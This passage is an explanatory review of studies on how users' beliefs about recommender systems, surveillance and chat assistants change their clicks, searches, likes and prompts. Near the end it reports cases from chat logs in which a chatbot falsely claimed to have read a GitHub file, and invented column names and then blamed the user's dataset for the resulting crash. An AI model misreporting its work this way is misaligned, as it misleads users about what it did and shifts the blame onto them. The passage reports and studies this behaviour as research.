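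The evidence on dwell time is weaker. Someone who uses listening time to signal their tastes should stay longer on songs they like and leave the others sooner, so their dwell times should vary more while the average stays about the same. The results were in that direction, but fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06 for each message). The paper's discussion incorrectly calls one of these changes significant. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence of people adapting their explicit feedback than their implicit feedback, although many TikTok users say they adapt both.

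The promise may have increased the number of ratings partly because people heard more songs. They spent about a fifth less time on each song, which leaves room for about a quarter more songs in five minutes, and they gave about 50% more ratings. The extra songs could therefore explain roughly half of the increase, even if people were no more likely to rate any given song. The promise had no clear effect on the number of ratings per song (0.17 on the regression's scale, with a standard error of 0.17), but the messages still had strong effects. Rushing through songs can still be strategic in the model's sense, because the listener gives up some enjoyment now to teach the system more.

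The main measure also adds likes and dislikes together, so it shows that beliefs changed how much people rated, but not that anyone misrepresented their taste. The additional ratings could all have been honest, from people who usually don't bother to rate songs. A preference learner that treats a missing rating as indifference would still make mistakes, because how often people leave songs unrated depends on what they think the system learns from. But this mistake is milder than the one it makes when a listener withholds a like from a song they love.

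People who often used music services responded more to the promise, giving 4.7 extra ratings, compared with 1.5 for occasional users. This fits the idea that frequent users had more to gain from good recommendations. The researchers had planned to look at TikTok users and people under 25 instead, but they accidentally left the TikTok question out of the survey and had only 72 participants under 25.

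### Were people trying to please the researchers?

Participants in experiments often do what they think the researchers want, a problem known as experimenter demand. Someone who reads that an algorithm uses likes may take this as a request to press like. Cen and colleagues argue that demand can't be the main explanation for their results, and parts of their argument are strong.

The best evidence is that people changed behaviour nobody had mentioned. The message about dwell time didn't refer to likes or dislikes, yet people who read it gave fewer of them. They had apparently assumed, as they might on Spotify, that ratings mattered, until they thought the system relied on something else. No instruction mentioned the pause and back buttons either, and people used such controls more when they expected recommendations. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a participant who was eager to please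 might also have neglected the ratings to concentrate on timing.

The paper also argues that the promise of recommendations gave participants no hint about how to behave, because each person saw only one description of the study. The description didn't hint at which buttons to use, but it did say that an algorithm would try to learn the participant's preferences, so someone who hoped the test would succeed had a reason to give the algorithm plenty of data.

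The argument from age is the weakest. Younger participants responded to the promise mainly by skipping faster, and older ones mainly by rating more and using the other controls. According to the paper, demand effects are unlikely to produce this pattern. However, only the difference in fast skips was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and younger and older people may have different ideas about how to be a helpful participant.

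The messages had about the same effect on the half of participants who were promised recommendations as on the half who weren't. This result is harder to explain, because if people adapted only to improve their own recommendations, the messages should have affected only those who expected to receive some.

The message about likes raised ratings by 0.32 on average in the paper's regression, which measures proportional changes on a log scale. If the effect came entirely from the half who expected recommendations, it would be about 0.64 for them and zero for the others. The estimated gap between the halves was −0.05, with a standard error of 0.17. The sample is therefore large enough to practically rule out a gap of 0.64, but not one of 0.2. The results for the message about dwell time look similar.

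So people also adapted when they had nothing to gain. Habit may explain some of this, since a person who steers Spotify every day might automatically do the same in a laboratory. Cooperation is another likely explanation. Someone told that a study is meant to learn what music people like, mostly from their ratings, can help by giving more ratings. The experiment can't separate cooperation with the algorithm from experimenter demand, because people would press the same buttons whether they wanted the algorithm to learn their taste or the researchers to succeed.

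Outside the laboratory, people who adapt to be understood will tend to make their feedback more accurate, as long as they are right about which signals count. But those who adapt to get a particular feed may have to misstate what they enjoy.

### What participants said about themselves

Participants described both kinds of behaviour when the survey asked about the platforms they normally use. Several try to help the algorithm, including one who leaves a playlist in some genre running for a day or two to get more recommendations like it, and another who gives a thumbs-up to mediocre songs by an artist they otherwise love. Others try to hide their tastes. To avoid being "pigeonholed", one YouTube user clicks "like" on videos they dislike and "dislike" on videos they like, and leaves the room while something plays. A system that learned from these ratings would get many of the user's tastes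 backwards. The user finds the videos they want through their subscriptions instead.

The share of people who use such strategies is uncertain. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions and, on average, counted 47% as showing a strategy, 28% as showing none and 25% as unclear. The sessions varied so much that a single one could easily have put the first figure at 30% or 65%. The 2023 theory paper by Cen and colleagues, which cites an earlier draft of the experiment, puts it at over half. Having two people classify the answers independently would have produced a more reliable number.

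People may also adapt without noticing. About half of the participants said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions, but those who reported no change also responded to the messages. They gave about two more ratings when they read that ratings counted and about three fewer when they read that dwell time did. If that is typical, surveys that ask people about their strategies will miss some of what people do.

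The experiment doesn't show how many participants were strategic, because it compares group averages, in which people who adapt in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers didn't estimate how much anyone liked a particular song or test whether the strategies worked. Participants' behavior during a session didn't affect the songs they heard in it, and the researchers don't report whether those who worked hardest to teach the algorithm got better recommendations at the end.

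### When steering helps a platform and when it misleads one

In their 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues modelled how strategic users affect a platform. The platform first commits to an algorithm and to a list of the types of user it can recognise. The viewer, who knows both, then chooses how to click. After each click, the platform updates its estimate of the viewer's type by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. The viewer weighs the quality of their long-run feed against a penalty for departing from naive clicking. A platform therefore can't prevent strategic clicking by waiting a few weeks to use new data, because these viewers don't mind when the benefits arrive.

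Suppose the viewer in their example, who skips comedies to get a feed of horror films, enjoys 80 out of 100 horror films and 60 out of 100 comedies. The platform sorts viewers into only three groups: horror fans, comedy fans and people who watch anything. It earns a point for each click. If the viewer clicks on everything they enjoy, they get an even mixture and click on 70% of it. If they click only on horror, they soon get nothing but horror and click on 80% of it. The viewer and the platform both gain from the deception, because both want the viewer to find something worth watching.

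More generally, the paper proves that users' strategic behaviour never hurts the platform when the two have the same payoff, and that it can help the platform when their payoffs are only partly aligned. The users are in effect compensating for a list of user types that is too crude to describe them.

A problem arises if the platform considers filtering out films it classes as toxic. Suppose these include 40 of the horror films this viewer enjoys and 30 of the comedies they dislike.

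| | Share enjoyed in a horror feed | Share enjoyed in a comedy feed | Share enjoyed in a mixed feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| With the filter | 40 of 60 (67%) | 60 of 70 (86%) | 100 of 130 (77%) |

With the filter in place, the viewer's best strategy would be to act like a comedy fan, and the share of recommendations they click on would rise from 80% to 86%. The platform can't foresee this because its log contains no clicks on comedies. If it treats all horror films alike, it expects the share to stay at 80%. If it looks at individual films, it expects a fall to 67% and may abandon a filter that would have served everyone better. The paper proves that such cases can arise even when the platform predicts the results of its current algorithm perfectly, so checking the model against current clicks can't rule them out.

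A more general theorem covers platforms with a much longer list of types, detailed enough to match almost any way of clicking. Even with that list, a tiny change to the algorithm can make a viewer switch strategies, which can make the forecast about as wrong as possible. The theorem proves that such users are possible, but not that they are common.

Adding types to the list can also backfire. Suppose the platform adds a type that closely matches how this viewer clicks when pretending to be a horror fan, but gives that type a feed the viewer dislikes. To keep the old feed, the viewer must now click even less naturally, which can leave both the viewer and the platform worse off. None of this happens with naive users, because they would click the same way under any algorithm, so a sufficiently detailed model of them stays accurate when the algorithm changes.

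The same reasoning casts doubt on a routine test, in which a platform tries a new algorithm on some users and gives it to everybody if those users press like more often. According to the music study, they may like the new recommendations less and be pressing the button to correct them. The messages in the experiment had a similar effect without any change to the algorithm. Redesigning a button, adding a help page or publishing a ranking formula, as X did when it released its code, could also change people's clicks by changing what they think the algorithm counts.

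The theory assumes that users know the algorithm completely. The paper suggests in a footnote that imperfect knowledge would make the problems worse, but leaves that case for later work. Imperfect knowledge could also weaken the good news. If the platform in the example already judged each film separately, a viewer who clicked on everything they enjoyed would get the best films of both kinds. A viewer who still believed in the three crude types would needlessly skip 60 enjoyable comedies, and the platform would lose those clicks.

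### Making it unnecessary to plan ahead

When platforms doubt one signal, they have often looked for another that people give less deliberately. Cen and colleagues expect users to adapt each time. If a platform that distrusts likes turned to scrolling speed, for example, users who found out would begin to scroll with care, as TikTok users already do.

They would rather platforms removed the reason for strategic behaviour. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users gain nothing by departing from naive clicking and if naive clicking gives them at least a minimum payoff. The second condition is needed because a platform that recommended only videos everyone hates would satisfy the first, since users couldn't improve the feed by clicking differently.

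The paper makes two suggestions. A platform can offer several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds, so that someone who wants comedies on Friday and documentaries on Sunday can choose a feed instead of disguising their clicks. It can also make complaining easy, which would help it find the users who don't fit its list of types. Both suggestions are sensible, but each gives people another control to form theories about. A viewer who suspects that the Friday feed affects the Sunday one will be careful in both, and the YouTube studies showed that many people lose faith in feedback buttons even when the buttons have some effect.

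The larger problem is that the definition covers how the algorithm works, and the paper deliberately sets aside how users see it. In the music experiment, people responded to what they had read, even though the songs were always random. If a platform made its algorithm trustworthy and nobody noticed, its users would keep clicking as before.

### How much planning to expect

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Craig Boutilier and two colleagues at Google Research expect most users not to behave strategically. They argue that people have very limited ability to reason about such a complex system and will rarely work out how everyone in it would respond to each other.

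Some of the disagreement is over the word "strategic." Boutilier and his colleagues use it, as game theorists do, only for actions that anticipate the moves of other agents. In one of their examples, a listener picks a track they don't much like because they expect it to bring better tracks by the same artist. Boutilier and his colleagues call this planning if the listener believes that the system follows a fixed rule or is trying to serve them. They might call it strategic if the listener were resisting a system that pushed its own content. The music study's definition of "strategic" covers both cases. This broader definition is more useful for learning preferences, because in both cases the choice of track is a misleading sign of what the listener enjoys.

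A factual disagreement remains about how often people look ahead at all. The experiment weakens the argument that they rarely do so because their reasoning is limited. Participants needed only one sentence about what the algorithm tracked, not a worked-out equilibrium, and their ratings changed within five minutes. But the researchers had just shown them that sentence, and someone scrolling in bed gets no such reminder. Boutilier and his colleagues give no data for their expectation, and the experiment doesn't measure what share of everyday clicks people plan, so both views could be partly right.

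### Evidence since the experiment

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a working platform. When Fedorova and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026, they still cited only a series of interview studies and one large experiment as evidence of strategic behaviour.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates a person whose opinions drift towards whatever they click on. One version of this person clicks at a fixed rate, and another clicks less over time. When recommendations strongly influenced opinions, the first ended up far from their original opinion and worse off, while the second stayed close to it. When the influence was weak, the two did about equally well. Clicking less was the better policy in most simulated cases. But the platform's policy stayed fixed throughout and the benefit came from resisting influence, so the simulation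 provides little evidence about whether withholding clicks gets people a better feed.

By design, what people did in the music player didn't affect what they heard next. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment on a platform where users' behaviour did affect their recommendations. As part of its content moderation, the platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, and the recommender learned from what they did and changed how much of the feed it gave to different categories. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, which the platform hadn't intended.

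The campaign didn't try to change anyone's theory of the algorithm, and nothing suggests that users were trying to steer their recommendations. But a recommender that learns from behaviour changed by a campaign would presumably learn in the same way from behaviour changed by a rumour that likes no longer count. The recommender may have learned something false by treating a passing response as a lasting taste. Or it may have picked up interests that the old feed had never given people a chance to show, and the paper recommends well-designed campaigns for that purpose. People stayed more engaged afterwards, which favours the second explanation if engagement reflects what they value.

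## Searches and likes before and after beliefs about observers changed

The music experiment changed what people believed about an algorithm. A news story or website redesign can likewise change what millions of people believe about who can see their searches and likes. If people's interests stay much the same, a change in their behaviour gives some idea of how much those beliefs matter.

People hold back for different reasons that look alike in a log. They may expect the system to use a click to personalise what it shows them later, which is the *b*·*v* in the choice rule. They may also think that an authority, such as a government or an employer, is watching, or that friends and colleagues can see. Covering these fears takes two more terms:

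log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *r* + *b*·*v* − *a* − *f*

Here *a* is the harm a person expects from an authority seeing the click, and *f* is the harm they expect from people they know seeing it. Each depends on how likely the person thinks those observers are to see the click and how bad that would be.

Suppose two people would each enjoy liking a political post (*r* = 1). One expects a like to fill their feed with unwanted politics (*b*·*v* = −1.5), and the other worries that colleagues will see it (*f* = 1.5). Both sums are −0.5, so each person presses like with probability 0.38. If the site then hides likes from other users, and both people know it, the first person's probability stays at 0.38 and the second's rises to 0.73.

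### Google searches after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends, which tracks the popularity of search terms, to follow 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the news.

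Some of the search terms came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, according to Priceonomics. Others were personal, such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment". StatsChat's *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014) explains that some searches might interest the government, while others might embarrass a person if a friend found out. The study could therefore look for fear of an authority (*a*) separately from fear of acquaintances (*f*).

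In the United States, searches for terms that might interest the government fell slightly while overall searches kept growing. *Chilling Effects*, by the legal scholar Penney (2016), reports a 5% fall for privacy-sensitive terms, and the later *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018) gives 4% for the version of the study published in 2017. Another draft reported a fall of roughly 10% for the terms that raters thought most likely to cause trouble with the government. Some news coverage said Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words altogether, which StatsChat called a wild exaggeration.

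Priceonomics reports that Americans didn't search less for the personal terms. This is consistent with people fearing the government, since the leaks gave nobody a new reason to think their friends could see their searches. The results abroad are less clear. Priceonomics reports that people in other countries did search less for personal terms, but StatsChat, writing about the 2014 version, found a change only in the United States.

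A fall of 5% could mean that everyone dropped one sensitive search in 20, or that one person in 20 stopped making sensitive searches altogether. A search engine that learns people's interests from their searches would slightly underestimate everyone's interest in sensitive topics in the first case, and miss a few people's interest entirely in the second. Google Trends can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't follow individuals.

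Penney lists other weaknesses. The study had no true control group, and Google Trends gives scaled popularity scores, not numbers of searches. People may also have continued their sensitive searches on another search engine, where Google could not record them. Penney also summarises a study of Microsoft's Bing by Sören Preibusch, which found that people changed their behaviour right after the disclosures but soon went back to their old habits.

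### Wikipedia traffic and a disputed drop

Wikipedia is useful for studying fear of surveillance because it doesn't choose articles for readers based on what they read before, so someone who avoids an article isn't trying to change what they are recommended.

Penney found 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on the Homeland Security list, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. To check that the subjects were sensitive, Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney takes this as a sign that people might avoid the subjects, but the average is below the scale's midpoint of 3.

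The analysis fits one straight line to the monthly views before the disclosures and another to the views afterwards:

views = *β*0 + *β*1 × month + *β*2 × after + *β*3 × months since June 2013 + error

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. *β*2 therefore measures a sudden jump or drop, and *β*3 measures a change in the slope. Penney left the article on Hamas out of most of the analysis because fighting in Gaza had sharply increased its views in two of the months.

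| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Monthly trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | 24% | Changed from rising to falling |
| The 30 most sensitive of these | 26% | Changed from rising to falling |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% (not significant) | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% (not significant) | No significant change |
| 26 of the most popular articles | Not significant | No significant change |
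| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | No significant change |

All of Wikipedia lost readers that June, so Penney subtracts 15 points from the other drops, leaving 11 points for the most sensitive terrorism articles and four for the security articles. That gap is the study's best evidence for a chilling effect, in which fear of surveillance deters people from reading. But the gap is only seven points, and one drop being statistically significant while the other wasn't doesn't establish that the two differed. The difference is more convincing after a correction for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, which gives drops of 25% and 7%.

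The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) pointed out that the study counted only views from desktop computers. Readers were gradually moving to phones, which could explain some of the later decline but not a sudden drop in one month.

The harshest criticism of Penney's work came from a lawsuit in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used it as evidence against the NSA. The US Justice Department paid a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objected that Penney's model assumes a single break in June 2013 and will tend to show one there. The total for the terrorism articles peaked in April and fell in May, before the public had heard of Snowden. The *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) mentions the Boston Marathon bombing that April as one possible reason for the peak.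 If the bombing made people curious about terrorism for a few weeks, some of the drop reflects that curiosity fading.

Two of Salzberg's other objections are weaker. One is that 35 of the 48 articles peaked before May 2013, but an article that peaked in 2012 could still lose readers in June 2013. The other is that half of the monthly totals fall outside the 95% confidence band around Penney's lines, but such a band normally shows the uncertainty in the line's position, and individual months can fall well outside it.

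A bigger problem is that the articles that dominate the total are about countries, which people look up for many reasons unrelated to terrorism. The four with the most views were about Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan. Salzberg argued that adding such different articles together hides what happened to each one. In the *Second Penney Declaration* (2019), Penney replied that studies of this kind normally use totals, and that the scale of Salzberg's graph of all 48 articles made most of them too small to see.

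Salzberg also added data from July 2015 to November 2018 and found no long-term decline from the level before the disclosures. Penney's claim of a lasting effect therefore looks doubtful. A brief effect is plausible, particularly given the Google results, but the April peak makes its size hard to estimate.

An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, described in Penney's 2018 declaration, gives better evidence that fear of an authority changes behaviour. People who read a reminder that their online activity could be monitored became less willing to express political opinions, especially if they thought their opinions were unpopular. Other news in June 2013 can't explain this result, but it concerns expressing opinions, which other people can see, rather than searching.

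Surveys suggest much larger effects than the traffic data. In a survey by Penney of more than 1,200 American internet users, 78% said that awareness of government surveillance would make them more careful about what they searched for. In a 2013 survey of 520 American writers by the association PEN, 16% said they had avoided searches or websites on controversial subjects. Writers may have more reason than most people to worry. Like the surveys about feeds, both of these count people rather than searches.

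### Hidden likes on X

On 12 June 2024, X stopped showing users what other people had liked. A post's author can still see who liked it, and X still uses likes to rank posts. The change should have reduced *f* for people who worried about friends, colleagues or strangers seeing their likes, while leaving *b* unchanged. If such worries had been keeping people from liking controversial posts, those posts should have started getting more likes.

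Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, tested this with 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, spanning the eight weeks before the platform hid likers' identities and the four weeks after. They classed politicians, political influencers, sex workers on the subscription site OnlyFans and people on a list of extremists as risky to be seen liking. Actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers were in the low-risk group.

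They then compared the change in likes between the two groups. Likes for the risky accounts rose by 1% relative to the others (95% confidence interval −2.3% to 4.4%). They also compared likes with reposts on the risky accounts' posts, because reposts had stayed public. Likes fell by 1% relative to reposts (interval −2.5% to 0.5%). Neither change was statistically significant.

Some kinds of account did gain likes relative to the low-risk group, including left-leaning political influencers (12.6%) and extremists (6.4%). But none gained likes relative to reposts, so Chuai and colleagues attribute the gains to something other than privacy. The US presidential campaign at the time may have made people more interested in politics.

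The paper treats an effect smaller than 1% as practically zero and concludes that the true effect was zero. This conclusion is too strong, because the first interval includes increases of up to 4.4%. The comparison with reposts is more precise but could miss part of an effect, because reposts might have risen too. If hiding likes had encouraged people to like a post, X might have shown it to more people, and some of them would have reposted it.

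Chuai and colleagues also asked 203 American users of X to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various subjects if their likes were public and if they were private. For six controversial subjects, including abortion, immigration and gun control, the average was about 38 when likes were public and 42 when they were private. For art, charities that fight hunger, and pop culture, it rose only from about 54 to 55.

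The paper concludes that the average public and private ratings didn't differ significantly, because their confidence intervals overlap. But the same people gave both ratings, so it's better to test how much each person's answer changed, and those changes were significant for all six controversial subjects. People seem a little more willing to like a controversial post in private, at least when a survey asks them to compare the two situations.

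Chuai and colleagues suggest that people didn't do what they said they would, as often happens. Another reason may be that many users didn't know about the change. About 46% of survey respondents first heard of it from the survey, and someone who still thinks everyone can see their likes has no reason to like more freely.

By a rough calculation, if likes rose in proportion to people's ratings, controversial posts would gain about 11% and the others about 3%, a gap of about 8%. If only half of users knew about the change, the gap would shrink to about 4%. That is just inside the interval for the comparison between accounts but above the interval for the comparison with reposts, so users not knowing about the change probably isn't the whole explanation.

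Chuai and colleagues found much the same result when they looked at likes four months after the change. People who had already heard about the change gave similar answers to everyone else, which indicates how informed people would respond, but not how many of the people pressing like were informed. They also note that a small number of very active users and bots give a large share of likes, and that some people already used a second account to like posts without others seeing.

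The null result also doesn't show how many people withhold likes to protect their feeds. People with that motive had no reason to change how they used likes, since a private like still affects what X recommends. To test for that motive, X would have to stop using some likes in its recommendations and tell users.

### What people think a private window hides

Private browsing, which some of Mozilla's volunteers used for YouTube, can offer that test only if people believe the private window protects them from the observer they fear. Otherwise, that fear may still affect what they do.

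A private window mainly protects people from others who use the same device, because the browser doesn't keep the history after the session. It doesn't hide their browsing from most observers elsewhere. In *Your Secrets Are Safe* (2018), Wu, Gupta and colleagues tested how well people understood this. Each of 460 participants read one of 13 explanations of private browsing, then answered questions about what would happen in 20 situations. Twelve of the explanations came from the desktop and mobile versions of six browsers, and one was a control.

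| Observer | What a private window does | What participants believed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone using the same device later | Removes the browsing history | Some explanations led people to misjudge whether the list of downloads would remain |
| Google, when the person is logged in | Doesn't stop Google from recording searches | More than half thought Google would keep no search history |
| Websites | Doesn't hide the device's IP address, which gives a rough location | About a quarter thought it did |
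| Employers, internet providers and governments | Doesn't stop most tracking | Some explanations made people more likely to think it did |

The figures for Google and IP addresses come from Science News Explores' *Incognito browsing is not as private as most people think*. The browsers' wording probably added to the confusion. Opera promised users that their secrets were safe, and Firefox encouraged them to "browse like no one's watching", according to Science News' *Private web browsing doesn’t mean no one is watching*.

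The belief about Google matters most for a system that learns preferences. Suppose someone is curious about a celebrity's divorce but doesn't want more celebrity news. They log in to Google in a private window and search for the divorce, wrongly believing that Google won't keep a record. Google then has a record of their curiosity only because they were mistaken. A better-informed person with the same curiosity might not search at all, and Google would have no record of it.

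The same window can also remove one fear and leave another. Someone who shares a laptop with their family may look up a medical condition in private because *f* has fallen to zero. But if they know their employer can monitor the network, *a* hasn't changed, and they may still avoid searching for a new job. Their private searches would then reflect their health worries well but understate how much they want to leave their job.

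People who use private windows also differ from those who don't. *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* notes that in earlier surveys, most people either didn't know about private browsing or didn't use it. Data from private sessions would therefore leave out most people, including many who hold back in ordinary windows because they don't know of an alternative.

Private sessions contain an unrepresentative selection of even one person's interests. Suppose someone makes 100 searches in a month, ten of them about their health, and uses a private window only for eight of the health searches. Health accounts for 2% of their ordinary searches (two of 92) and 100% of their private ones, but 10% of their searches overall. To find the overall share, a search engine would need both sets of searches and would have to know that they came from the same person. The person may have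 opened the private window to prevent it from knowing that.

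## What chat assistant users think happens to their prompts

People have the same reasons to be cautious with a chat assistant as with a search engine, and they may also wonder whether the assistant will learn from what they type. Their beliefs about this affect which facts they include, how often they complain and when they start again in a new chat.

### Where a message can end up

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three places where a chat product can hold information. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while people chat. The context is the text the model receives before each reply, including the conversation so far. External memory is whatever the product stores outside the model, such as notes about a user or logs of old chats.

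Every message enters the current context. It may also go into assistant memory or the training data for a later model. Even if it goes into neither, the company may keep a copy for a while.

The main assistants handle these steps differently. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that memory is on by default for individual users and that Claude saves topics during the conversation. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that human reviewers read some chats and suggest better replies for training.

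| | ChatGPT (personal accounts) | Claude (consumer plans) | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on later chats | Can use saved memories and past chats if memory is on | Uses saved topics unless the user turns memory off | Can use past chats, depending on settings |
| Training | If "Improve the model for everyone" is on | If the user allows it; safety reviews can also lead to training | If "Keep activity" is on |
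| Effect of rating an answer | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | If "Keep activity" is off, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats |
| Temporary chat | No new memories and no training | No new memories and no training; Anthropic keeps the chat for 30 days by default | No training; Google keeps the chat for 72 hours |

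OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describe some of the rules on ratings, which could easily surprise people. Someone who has opted out of training and gives one bad answer a thumbs-down may hand over everything else they typed in that conversation. A user who knows this has a reason not to rate answers about their health or their boss, so complaints about those answers will be missing from the data.

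### Early theories about ChatGPT

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users about what they thought happened to their messages. Four thought of the process as something like magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Eight imagined a "super searcher" that looks up keywords on the internet or in a database and combines the results. Six, all with technical backgrounds, knew that a trained model generates the answer word by word.

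The participants also had two theories of how their messages improve the system. Eight thought ChatGPT used the messages to judge whether people were satisfied, and learned to give more answers like the ones that satisfied them. Ten thought the messages themselves became training data and could influence ChatGPT's answers to other people. Both theories are partly right. RLHF uses judgements of quality, but a model trained this way can also memorise details from the conversations. One participant who held the first theory couldn't see how a zip code in a prompt could affect a future answer.

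Two participants believed they were training a personal model. One had noticed that ChatGPT's answers got much better over the course of a conversation. The improvement was evidence for this belief, but it didn't show that the model had learned anything permanently, because each reply could draw on a longer conversation while the model's weights stayed the same.

This theory gives people a reason to make corrections they would otherwise skip. Suppose someone gets the answer they need, but in bullet points, which they dislike. Typing "no bullet points next time" is a small nuisance, worth −1 to them. If they expect it to improve each of their next ten chats by 0.2, the sum in the choice rule is −1 + 10 × 0.2 = 1, and they type it with probability 0.73. If they dislike bullet points just as much but think every chat starts afresh, the sum is −1 and the probability is 0.27.

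If memory is off, the correction won't carry over to the next chat. The person may repeat it a few times and then give up, as some YouTube viewers did with "Not interested". A preference learner that counts complaints would infer that the person strongly disliked bullet points and later came to mind them less. The interviews don't document anyone going through this sequence, so how often it happens is unknown.

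### Facts left out and facts made up

Fifteen of the 19 participants edited what they told ChatGPT to protect their privacy, and ten of them left out or falsified sensitive details. One gave a false weight when asking for diet and exercise advice and named a different college when asking for career advice. Another had ChatGPT proofread a research paper one or a few sentences at a time because they feared it would remember the whole paper.

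A system could learn the wrong things from such conversations. It might infer that the researcher cared about grammar but not whether the paper's argument made sense. If the user ignored a diet plan that suited the false weight, the system might learn to avoid advice that was right for the person described. Another participant wanted financial advice but wouldn't give details of his income and children, so he got a generic answer and ended the conversation. The system might infer that he wasn't interested in financial advice.

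Fear that chats will be used for training explains only some of this caution. Participants also worried about OpenAI's staff reading their chats, the company selling their data, and friends or professors finding out that they used ChatGPT. Only three mentioned the risk of a model memorising their words before the interviewers explained it, and most of the others remained unconcerned afterwards. Excluding chats from training would therefore not make everyone candid.

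ChatGPT did train on conversations by default, so people who held back for that reason were right about the default. But 14 of the 19 didn't know they could opt out, so they gave feedback without knowing their options, whereas someone who imagines a personal model misunderstands what the system does.

Assistant memory has since made false details more of a problem. In a system without memory, a made-up college affects only the conversation where the user mentions it, but ChatGPT could now save it and use it in career advice months later.

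### Does a chat end when the window closes?

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China about AI assistants' memory, mainly ChatGPT's. The participants were 19 to 27 years old and unusually well educated, and the paper doesn't report how many held each theory. The table's last column and the behaviour in its third row are deductions from the participants' theories.

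| Theory of memory | What people may do | What a learner could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts only as long as the chat window | Open a new chat to escape a bad instruction | The old chat solved the problem |
| It adds conversations to the model's training data | Leave out personal or unpublished material | The person doesn't need help with those subjects |
| The assistant selects and summarises what matters | Tell it to "remember" something | A temporary instruction is a lasting preference |
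| No clear idea | Leave the memory settings alone | The person is happy with what the assistant has stored |

One participant found that the assistant kept rewriting code to meet the first requirement they had given, so they started "a completely new environment". Opening a new chat removes the old conversation from the context, but if memory is on, the product may add parts of it back. Another participant's questions about combustion resurfaced in answers about an unrelated course.

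Zhang, Ma and colleagues point out that people who think an assistant remembers nothing beyond the current chat window may also reveal more. Their false belief then makes the record more accurate, as it does when someone wrongly trusts a private browser window to stop Google from recording a search. If the product corrects the belief, users may become more guarded and the data may get worse.

One participant imagined the assistant extracting important points and storing them in a separate memory, which was the theory closest to how ChatGPT works today. Another complained that ChatGPT showed when it updated a memory but not when it used one. OpenAI now lists sources below some personalised replies, which should help people check their theories, although the list may be incomplete.

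### What programmers expected a chatbot to do

Chat logs supplement interviews about users' beliefs by showing what users ask for. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot could read and write text but couldn't browse the web, run code or remember earlier conversations.

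The researchers used language models to search 11,429 English conversations containing Python code for requests that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked, then checked the candidates by hand. Removing duplicates and conversations in other languages left 754 conversations, 450 of which contained at least one such request. Three researchers separately labelled a sample of 30 conversations and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.72 after discussion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

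| What the request assumed | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can read web pages | 221 | 25.3% |
| It works like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% |
| It can run code | 84 | 35.7% |
| It can produce pictures, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% |
| It remembers earlier conversations | 8 | Not reported |
| It can act on the user's computer | 7 | Not reported |
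| It knows about software released after its training | 6 | 0% |
| It clears the conversation on command | 5 | 0% |

These counts are minimums, because the automatic search will have missed some cases. They also measure requests rather than beliefs, since a person who asks a chatbot to run code may be testing it, or may have pasted in a homework assignment without reading it closely.

The refusal rates help explain why some misconceptions last. A text-only chatbot can't easily fake a picture, but it can falsely claim to have read a web page. In one conversation, the chatbot said it had reviewed a file on the code-sharing site GitHub. In another, a user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse the data. The chatbot invented some of the column names, and when the program crashed, it told the user to check the dataset. A user who believes this explanation will blame the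 data rather than the chatbot's answer.

Using internet addresses as a rough stand-in for people, O'Brien and colleagues found that 18% of those who expected the chatbot to read web pages did so in more than one conversation. None of the 62 who asked for non-text output did so again. People may have learned from the obvious failures and not from the faked successes. Or those who met an obvious failure may have stopped using the chatbot and so disappeared from the log. It is unclear from the study which explanation is right, but under either one, a company that treats return visits as a sign of good answers would be rewarding faked successes.

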